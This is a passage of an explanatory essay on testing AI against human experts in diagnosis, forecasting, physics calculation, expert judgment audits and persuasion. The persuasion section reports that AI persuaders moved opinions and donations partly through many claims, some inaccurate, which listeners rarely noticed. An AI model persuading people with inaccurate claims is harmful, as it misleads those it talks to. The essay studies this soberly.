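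On diagnosis from a written record, the evidence favours Emanuel and Khosla. Whyte is right that Microsoft's test is a simulation, but Brodeur and colleagues used real patients and blinded judges, and their model still outperformed physicians. Emanuel and Khosla's claim about care goes well beyond this evidence, because a correct diagnosis helps only if the right treatment follows and the patient accepts it, and neither study measured whether patients got better. The *Nature* result also matters, because a patient who can't describe the problem to a chatbot won't benefit from its accuracy. Both sides have interests at stake, since Khosla invests in technology companies and the association represents physicians.

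epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary written for clinicians, takes a position between them. It suggests that AI may now offer good second opinions but should remain an aid until researchers have tested it on patients as they arrive. Microsoft plans a study of that kind with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* says that it will examine how well the system sorts patients in emergency waiting rooms.

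### Forecasts and the Brier score

Forecasting has cleaner outcomes than medicine. The event happens or it doesn't, a forecaster rarely has any influence over it, and nobody can have memorised the answer to a question about next month. Forecasters give probabilities, so testers need a way to score a probability against a yes or a no. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

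Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.64 and 0.36. Somebody who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The squaring rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is:

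p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is uncertainty in the world, which no forecaster can remove. The term before it is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when q equals p. If an event's true probability is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, while an exaggerated forecast of 0.8 raises it to 0.28.

But the outcome of one event is very weak evidence about who judges better. In that example, the forecaster who exaggerated is worse but gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Across many such questions, the better forecaster's advantage averages 0.04 per question with a standard deviation of 0.196, so a tester needs about 190 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Questions about the same election or the same war are not independent, so a test that includes them needs more.

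Superforecasters, a small group with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, are AI's toughest human competition. Philip Tetlock, who had found that specialists forecast no better than newspaper readers, later helped to identify them. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with language models on questions whose answers nobody could have known when the forecasts were made. In October 2025, the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster would get those scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of about 72% or 68%, respectively. The superforecasters' score is for the median of their forecasts, so a model could trail it and still match a typical member of the group.

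Results in open tournaments that year were similar. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth, ahead of most of the people who entered but behind the best.

These results are over a year old and include none of today's leading models. The institute's trend line projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. We therefore can't use the 0.02 gap from 2025 to determine whether models or superforecasters are ahead in December 2026.

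### Physics problems with hidden answers

A calculation has a right answer even if nobody has published it, which let *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) test AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics. Specialists contributed problems related to current research, with answers that were easy to check but hard to guess or look up. Most specialists took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to alter the answer. A leading expert could typically solve a problem in a day or less, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialism would need much longer.

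One problem concerns a type of black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find a paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations and write a program that can handle points where they break down. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day. Two weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that would have been obvious to an expert.

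Chandra and colleagues converted symbolic answers into numbers so that they wouldn't have to rely on another model to grade them. They gave the agents values for the physical quantities, including some irrelevant ones, and compared the results with the answer key.

| Agent's model | Correct with web search (of 50) | Correct without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
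| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's 49 correct answers cost an average of $2.33 per problem. Each agent made only one full attempt at the set, and the 95% interval for Astra's score runs from about 89% to nearly 100%. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) found that research-level problems were mostly unsolved. The two sets of problems differ, but that difference can't explain such a large change in 20 months.

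The agents did almost as well without web search, so they must have memorised a good deal of the physics literature. But the exact results were not public, so the agents could not simply have recalled the answers. Another gap in the test is that no physicist took it. When Chandra and colleagues say that agents now match world experts at calculation, they are comparing the agents with the people who wrote the problems, some of whom had used AI tools to solve them.

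The test covers only the last stage of a physicist's work. Somebody first has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation, and a good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues' impression from experience, which they can't quantify, is that current agents are poor at changing direction like this and dwell on details that people find dull when proposing their own problems. This fits the results of *TASTE*, where models struggled to predict which research proposals experts would prefer.

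### When the answer key is weaker than the machine

Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked it wrong on several other problems. When they took these problems back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's. The specialists would have lost those marks if their original answers had been graded against the corrected solutions.

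A simple model shows why errors in the answer key account for more of a machine's apparent mistakes as the machine improves. Suppose the machine is right with probability a and the key is wrong with probability e, say 10%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that the two never give the same wrong answer. The machine's measured score is then a(1 − e), and the share of its apparent mistakes that are really the key's is ae / (1 − a(1 − e)).

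| Machine's true accuracy | Measured score | Share of supposed mistakes where the machine is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 13% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 47% |
| 98% | 88% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

A tester can blame a weak machine for nearly every mismatch with the experts' answer key and seldom be wrong. But if the machine is right 98% of the time and the key 90%, blaming the machine is wrong in five mismatches out of six. Even a perfect machine can't score above 90% against that key, so a reader who sees several systems stuck just below that level may conclude that progress has stopped. A machine can score higher only by repeating the key's errors, which means that near the top of the scale, a machine that copies the experts' mistakes can outscore one that is always right.

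If testers correct the key by rechecking only the answers that a machine seems to have got wrong, its score can rise but never fall. They will miss any error that the machine shares with the key, because the two answers match. Shared errors are unlikely with long numerical answers, unless the specialist and the machine both relied on the same faulty published formula, but they will be common with yes-or-no questions. Testers can look for them by also rechecking a random sample of matching answers. They can also give disputed problems to somebody who hasn't seen either solution and so can't be swayed by a persuasive one.

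Physicians can't re-examine a patient from a 2017 journal article the way physicists can repeat a calculation. If MAI-DxO proposed a better diagnosis than the one the journal printed, the automated marker would count it as an error, and the evidence needed to correct the score might no longer exist. Some of the 17% of cases that the system missed could be of this kind, but nobody knows how many.

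Testers can also write questions that they couldn't answer themselves. In the one *TheoPhysEval* problem that no agent solved, the solver gets a curve and must find an equation that would produce it. The writer of such a problem can start from the equation and draw the curve, which is far easier than working backwards. But a different equation may also fit, so the tester still has to recognise a correct answer they hadn't thought of. The wording may also be unclear, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution to this problem involves some play on the terms of the question.

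## What experts know that is not in the record

Physicians notice things at the bedside that a written record leaves out, such as a patient's colour or a pause before an answer. Experts also have skills they can use but can't fully explain. Some philosophers and sociologists have concluded that a machine can never fully take over an expert's judgment.

### Three arguments that some expertise cannot be copied

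The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a million others, but usually can't say how they do it. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi explained that we attend to the face as a whole (focal awareness) and rely on its features without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). The features look different when we examine them one by one, so an expert who tries to list the cues behind a judgment may give a poor account of it.

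Polanyi was mainly interested in how people know things, but others have used his observation to argue about machines:

1. Experts rely partly on knowledge that they can't put into words.
2. A machine can have only the knowledge that somebody has put into words or rules for it.
3. So a machine can't have all of an expert's knowledge.

The second premise was a fair description of programs like MYCIN, whose builders had to write out specialists' knowledge as rules.

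In 1980 the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages of skill in a report for the US Air Force. A novice cook follows the recipe exactly. An advanced beginner turns down the heat when the oil smells burnt, and a competent cook plans the order of the dishes. At the fourth stage, proficiency, people see at once what a situation calls for but still have to think about how to respond. A proficient driver senses that the car is going too fast on a wet bend, then decides whether to brake. An expert driver's foot is already off the accelerator. The brothers' argument against AI runs as follows:

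1. Beginners follow rules, while experts respond directly to the whole situation.
2. A computer can only follow rules.
3. So a computer may become competent but can't become an expert.

The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy object that there is no evidence for distinct stages, and that experts often reason slowly, as chess players do when they calculate several moves ahead. Stuart Dreyfus thought chess was a special case, because a player can picture a future position as completely as the present one. The argument doesn't depend on the stages, however. It requires only that experts make some decisions without following rules, as the neonatal nurses seem to have done.

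Harry Collins, the sociologist who passed for a gravitational-wave physicist, places expertise in the group instead of the individual. In *Artifictional Intelligence*, an interview with Richards, he says that human intelligence is essentially collective and that AI's builders are mistaken in trying to reproduce a brain. Applied to expert judgment, his argument is:

1. The practitioners of a field work out together what counts as good judgment, and their standards keep changing.
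2. People can learn those standards and keep up with them only by spending time among practitioners.
3. A machine doesn't spend time among practitioners.
4. So a machine can't fully acquire their judgment or keep it up to date.

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) cite gravitational-wave physicists who explained how they had decided to ignore a fringe paper. An outsider who had only the paper might have taken it seriously. Collins himself gave an outdated answer about underground detectors after he had drifted away from the physicists, which also fits his argument.

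### What learning from examples answers

A neural network can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs without anyone specifying how people recognise them. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings until its answers fit the examples. It can then recognise faces in new photographs.

This refutes the second premise of the argument based on Polanyi. It also refutes the Dreyfus brothers' second premise, if "rules" means rules about the expert's subject. Their argument requires that meaning, because they claimed that experts outgrow such rules. A network does follow rules of arithmetic, but those are not rules about faces. The first premise of each argument can still be true. Experts may be unable to explain their judgments, but a machine can learn from what they do without an explanation.

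Philosophers disagree about why some knowledge is hard to put into words. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), Collins holds that the physics of riding a bicycle could be written out in full, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use it. The paper argues instead that nobody could write such a skill down, even in principle, because too many variables continuously affect one another. Both views allow that a neural network could learn the skill. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that some language models may already have tacit knowledge, meaning an internal structure that explains their behaviour without any explicit rule.

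*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could learn something from experts' behaviour that the experts had not put into words. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and summarised in three steps how the tutors respond to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write out how the experts think. People with no experience of tutoring maths then read either the three-step summary or GPT-4o's account and replied to new mistakes.

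Those who had read GPT-4o's guidance scored about half a point higher out of 10 than those who had read the three steps based on the interviews. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without the conversations did no better than the three steps, so the gain came from the experts' behaviour. But GPT-4o also did the scoring, and the higher-scoring replies were more caring but not significantly more useful. GPT-4o's guidance had given more prominence to steps such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, which is a real part of tutoring but not the hardest part to put into words.

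Learning from examples is a weaker reply to Collins. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024), he accepts that the new systems could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. This weakens his second premise, because practitioners write a great deal online. But a network can learn only what its examples reflect. If physicists dismiss a paper in conversation and nobody writes about it, a model trained on their publications has nothing to learn from. A model trained on recordings of those conversations might learn to make the same decision, so this part of his argument concerns what machines have access to, not what they are able to learn.

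### Tacit knowledge and unrecorded information

Unrecorded information consists of facts about a case that the expert perceives but that are missing from the data given to the machine. For example, a physician may learn that a patient takes blood thinners and not enter it in the chart. The physician could easily state this fact, which makes it different from tacit knowledge, such as that of a radiologist who reads a scan well but can't say how.

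Tacit skill and access to unrecorded information are easy to confuse because either can make an expert better than a machine, but they require different remedies. More examples may help a machine learn a tacit skill, but other patients' charts cannot show that this patient takes blood thinners. The machine would need a question, a sensor or a better record to find that out. The neonatal nurses had both advantages. Even after interviews had identified the cues they relied on, a machine with only the laboratory results could not have used those cues.

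Medicine now records more of what happens in the consulting room, using "ambient" AI systems that listen to the visit and draft the note. These drafts still leave things out. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 AI-generated sentences and found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and invented content at 1.47%. Omissions are also harder for a busy clinician to notice. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three such products, describes a visit in which the clinician asked about allergies, the patient answered and the clinician prescribed a drug, but the note didn't mention allergies. An AI that later relied on this note would lack information that everyone in the room had.

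More information can improve a model's advice, but the advice may still be incomplete. In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026), clinicians reviewed a model's answers to health questions when it had none, some or all of a person's record. When the model had no record, its answer to a question about insomnia didn't suggest that the person might stop one of their medicines. When it had a full record, its answer pointed out that someone with symptoms of bronchitis had a history of blood clots and took a contraceptive pill, which made an in-person check advisable. Even with full records, its answers sometimes missed facts that the clinicians thought relevant.

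### A test of whether the expert adds information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether an expert is using information that the recorded data lack. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because a less accurate expert may still have information that the algorithm lacks. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity X, an unrecorded quantity U and some noise. An algorithm uses X perfectly. The expert perceives both X and U, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and judges inconsistently. The algorithm may predict better overall, but it can't learn what the expert knows about U.

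The test starts from the null hypothesis that the expert adds nothing. If Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the expert's prediction, this means:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

In words, once we know a case's recorded features, the expert's prediction gives us no further information about the outcome. The test has five steps:

1. Pair cases whose recorded features are identical or nearly identical.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
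3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction meant for the other. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. Alur and colleagues did it 1,000 times.
5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the expert really made, with a coin toss to settle ties. If the share is very small, reject the null hypothesis.

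An expert who uses only the recorded features cannot distinguish two cases in which those features are identical. If the expert's predictions for the two cases differ, chance determined which case got which prediction, so the original predictions should be no more accurate than the same predictions shuffled between matching cases.

Suppose ten patients form five pairs, with identical records within each pair. In every pair, the physician admits one patient and sends the other home, and one of the two turns out to have a serious bleed. A shuffled version of these decisions uses a coin flip for each pair to decide whether to swap them. If the physician admitted the right patient in all five pairs, any swap would turn two correct decisions into two errors, so a shuffled version would do as well only if no pair were swapped. The probability of that is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32 (about 3%), so a perfect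 result is fairly good evidence that the physician knew something that wasn't in the records. If the physician was right in four of the five pairs, a shuffled version would do at least as well 6 times in 32, or 19% of the time, so that result is weak evidence.

Many pairs contribute nothing to the test. If the physician admits both patients, or if both turn out to be fine, swapping the decisions doesn't change the number of errors.

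### Emergency physicians and a nine-item score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps them decide by combining nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. Under guidelines, physicians may send home patients who score 0 or 1.

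Admission counted as the right decision if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met one of these conditions.

| Who is admitted | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
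| Everyone scoring above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught almost as many of the serious cases as the physicians did, while sending more of the other patients home. The cut-off of 7 gives the highest number of correct decisions, but only because counting decisions this way gives equal weight to a missed bleed and an unnecessary night in hospital. That cut-off would have missed more than a quarter of the patients who needed admission.

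Even so, the physicians knew things that the score did not include. Alur and colleagues formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items. In 44 pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have changed the number of errors, and the physicians had made the right choice in 42 of them. Coin tosses would do that well about once in 18 billion attempts. They report a p-value below 0.001, which is the lowest result a test with 1,000 shuffles can give.

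The result is convincing, but the gain in accuracy was small because the physicians admitted so many people that they rarely made different decisions about two patients with the same record. In those 44 pairs, they got 20 more right than the roughly 22 expected from guessing. That is 40 extra correct decisions among 2,000 patients, or two percentage points.

The test doesn't show what the physicians knew. Blood thinners are a plausible example. They make severe bleeding more likely, but the score leaves them out and a patient's electronic record may not mention them.

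### Combining the physician and the algorithm

If a physician and an algorithm each know something the other doesn't, the two together could do better than either alone. The same team pursued this idea with the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024). Matching identical patients leaves too few in each group to show where a physician's opinion helps most. Even when compared on only nine items, 2,893 patients had 669 different profiles, most shared by only a handful of people. Alur and colleagues therefore sorted patients into seven larger groups, within which simple decision trees could no longer predict who would do badly.

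The physicians' decisions still carried information within these groups. But when Alur and colleagues added those decisions to the algorithm's predictions for 724 new patients, the mean squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

Using physicians selectively looked more promising. One policy automatically admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, which accounted for 7.6% of decisions, and left the rest to the physicians. This made no difference to the results, because the physicians had admitted everyone in that group anyway. Another policy automated 86% of decisions and used the physicians' judgment for only one group. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who needed admission and 53.6% of those who didn't, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for the physicians.

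Among 1,000 similar patients, the second policy would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but miss about 10 additional serious cases. Alur and colleagues warn that it may be unsuitable for real use, because the guidelines call for catching at least 99% of serious cases. They also chose it after seeing how the possible policies performed on the test patients, so its results may overstate how well it works. And it hardly improves on using the score alone. In the full sample, a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 2 caught 97% of the serious cases and admitted 57% of the other patients.

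*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* dealt with physicians who had examined their patients. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), the radiologists saw only the same chest X-rays as the algorithms, so any advantage they had must have come from reading the images better. Three radiologists and eight algorithms looked for a collapsed lung in 500 X-rays, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the reference standard. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well.

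Alur and colleagues then looked at the 148 patients, or 29.6%, for whom all eight algorithms gave a positive answer. They report that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Reader | Collapsed lungs identified (of 106) | Other patients correctly cleared (of 42) | Total correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
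| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Two radiologists got one more patient right than the algorithms did, and the third did worse. Alur and colleagues instead used a measure of correlation, which is zero for anyone who always answers "yes". That measure is reasonable for testing whether the radiologists add information, but it doesn't show that they were right more often.

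The first radiologist's readings were informative all the same. In this group, 72% of patients had a collapsed lung. Among those the radiologist marked positive, the figure was 79%, and among those marked negative, it was 49%. Alur and colleagues proved that when no algorithm in a chosen set can tell a group's members apart, using the expert's prediction reduces the mean squared error by at least:

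4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly the expert's predictions and the outcomes vary together. For this radiologist it is about 0.055, which guarantees that the error falls by at least about 0.012. Giving everyone a 72% chance produces an error of 0.203, so the new error would be 0.191 or lower. A radiologist who is right no more often than the algorithms can therefore still improve the algorithms' estimates.

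This evidence is less certain because the five radiologists who set the reference standard may share habits with the three who were tested. The eight algorithms also date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones may have learned to detect what they missed.

### Information that does not change the decision

A better estimate is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose that missing a collapsed lung is five times as bad as treating one that isn't there. A physician should then treat any patient whose chance of having one is above 1 in 6, or about 17%. The radiologist's reading moves a patient's chance from 72% to either 79% or 49%. Both are far above 17%, so the physician should treat all 148 patients whatever the radiologist thinks, and asking the radiologist would not help.

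In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) criticised tests like Alur and colleagues' on these grounds. They define the value of an expert's answer as the expected benefit of the best action given that answer, minus the expected benefit, given the same answer, of the action the machine would have chosen alone. If the machine's action is still the best one, the value is zero. They proved that this value, averaged over all the answers the expert might give, equals the value of consulting the expert, and checked the proof by computer.

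The study then compared a chest X-ray model with five radiologists on five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When the two kinds of error were equally bad, the readings that most improved the predictions also tended to matter most for decisions, with an average correlation of 0.48. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, this correlation disappeared. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's readings never changed the best action. In the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, 97% of readings did not change the best action.

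The costs in that experiment were invented, and in a real clinic an expert may also suggest an option that nobody had listed. But the criticism is sound, and it means a machine can make decisions as good as an expert's without knowing everything the expert knows, provided the missing facts rarely change which decision is best.

### What passing the test leaves open

Passing Alur and colleagues' test shows that an expert adds something to a particular set of recorded features, but a machine with more information might not need the expert. The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine facts. Some of what the physicians seemed to know could be elsewhere in the chart, such as in the patient's medicines, earlier bleeds or the nurse's notes, and a language model that read the whole chart might find it. None of these studies included a language model.

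Repeating the test with full charts would be difficult because no two patients have the same chart. Researchers could instead pair patients who have the same predicted risk under a particular model, which Alur and colleagues' method allows, but the result would then apply only to that model.

The pairing test also can't detect tacit knowledge of the recorded features. An expert who reads X-rays better than any machine still can't tell apart two patients with identical X-rays, so the test would miss that skill. The 2024 methods can detect it because they compare the expert with a limited set of algorithms, but if the expert has also met the patient, they can't distinguish skill from extra information.

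The test needs outcomes, so it can't be used in fields such as editing. Even where outcomes exist, a small study may fail to detect real expertise. When the analysis was limited to the 100 closest pairs of bleeding patients, only six pairs were informative. The physicians were right in five, and the p-value was 0.061.

Results are also hard to interpret when the expert's decision affects the outcome. An admitted patient may have an urgent procedure that nobody would have performed had they gone home, which would make the decision to admit look better than it was. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited in their study because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure.

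The problem is worse in teaching and advising, where the purpose of a decision is to change what happens. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flagged struggling students. The advisers could choose from 20 kinds of help, such as correcting a student's timetable or sending them to a careers office. For five of these, the choice of whom to help was related to later grades or whether students stayed enrolled in ways that the recorded data didn't explain, whereas chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests.

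Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of the help given was "plausibly" targeted by expert judgment, but they prove that this kind of data can't establish that it was. If a kind of help works, students who receive it will do better even if advisers choose them at random. Establishing that expert judgment targeted the help would require an experiment that varies who gets it.

In 1,888 comments, advisers mentioned money troubles, career plans and problems in students' personal lives, none of which the software's administrative data included. They learned these things by talking to students, so a machine working from enrolment records would have had no access to them. But once an adviser has typed them into a note, a language model can read them.

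## Live conversation and decisions under time pressure

In a live setting, the problem changes while the expert is working on it. A clumsy question can make a patient less willing to answer the next one, and a canvasser who opens with the wrong argument may not get to try another. The other person may lose interest or get worse during a delay, and nobody can take back a remark. Microsoft's step-by-step diagnosis test had one of these features, since each answer affected what to ask next. But the gatekeeper in that test would wait as long as necessary and never became anxious or bored.

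### AI against expert persuaders

Persuasion is a convenient live skill to test because researchers can measure a listener's opinion just before and after the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held a total of 18,978 conversations.

Three of the experiments concerned opinions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, chatted by text with a persuader, then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and six exchanges. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and a persuader's effect is the difference between its participants' final ratings and the control group's. The AI persuaders were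 general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues known 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
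| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives to try hard. About the top tenth of the tournament's 1,154 entrants went on to face the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the policy positions that everyone argued for. The best persuaders in each expert group won up to £1,000, and the debaters earned a further bonus for each conversation, based on how their effect compared with the AI's.

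Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9 in the first two experiments. However, each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person well, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates towards the group's average. The result makes it unlikely that many debaters equal the AI, but the study could have missed a single exceptional persuader.

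Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

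After coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI. Their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable factual claims. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may not have helped at all. In the same experiment, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards.

The same experiment included a slowed AI. At full speed, the AI wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters had taken 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues made the slowed AI wait 92 seconds on average and aimed for an average of 51 words. Models only loosely obey instructions about length, so the researchers reset the target every day:

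new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

E is the average they wanted, p is the share of the conversations already collected, and M is the average length so far. If the AI had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations, the target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Over all the conversations, the slowed AI averaged 55 words, compared with 59 for the coached debaters.

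The AI's lead over those debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), which passes an equivalence test with a margin of two points.

Conversations with the slowed AI averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the AI wrote roughly 350 words per conversation and the debaters 280. If anything, this suggests that the debaters were slightly more persuasive per word.

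Hackenburg and colleagues think the full-speed AI wins because it makes more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims. Coaching increased their claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies a total of about 4.6.

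People may also respond differently to a partner they take for a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. Slowing the AI made it seem more human to Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, so it may have lost this advantage as well as its speed. However, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no difference in a chatbot's effect on people's views about immigration when it introduced itself as a human instead of an AI.

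### Whether speed is part of the skill

Whether a tester should slow the AI down depends on what the test is for. A charity deciding who should answer its text messages has no reason to, because fast, detailed replies are part of what it would be paying for. Speed is also part of human expertise, since an emergency physician who reaches the right decision in a minute is better than one who needs an hour.

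A test of expert judgment should try to separate choosing what to say from typing it. With equal time and space, the AI chose arguments about as well as champion debaters. It still matched the experts, though this is a weaker result than the 4.6-point lead suggests.

The lead also depends on the medium. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, but people speak at roughly 150. Aloud, a debater could deliver a 54-word reply in about 20 seconds, while the AI would need two minutes for its 294 words and the listener might interrupt. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech. Their software stopped people from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, so they may have replied more slowly than they would in ordinary texting.

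Persuasive advice can also be wrong. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy, as their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The experiments show that AI is good at changing minds, which is an expert skill in campaigning, but they don't show that it would make a sound adviser.

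### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured actual donations rather than stated views. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with an unpolitical chat, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

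This makes the AI more than three times as effective, but the ratio is imprecise because the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is more precise, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

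In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that results with only fractions of a pound at stake may not carry over to real donations. By its own figures, AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, who gave an average of about £36.50 of their own money. The experiment also took the canvassers away from face-to-face conversation, where they presumably had most of their experience.

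### Why persuasion in the world may lag

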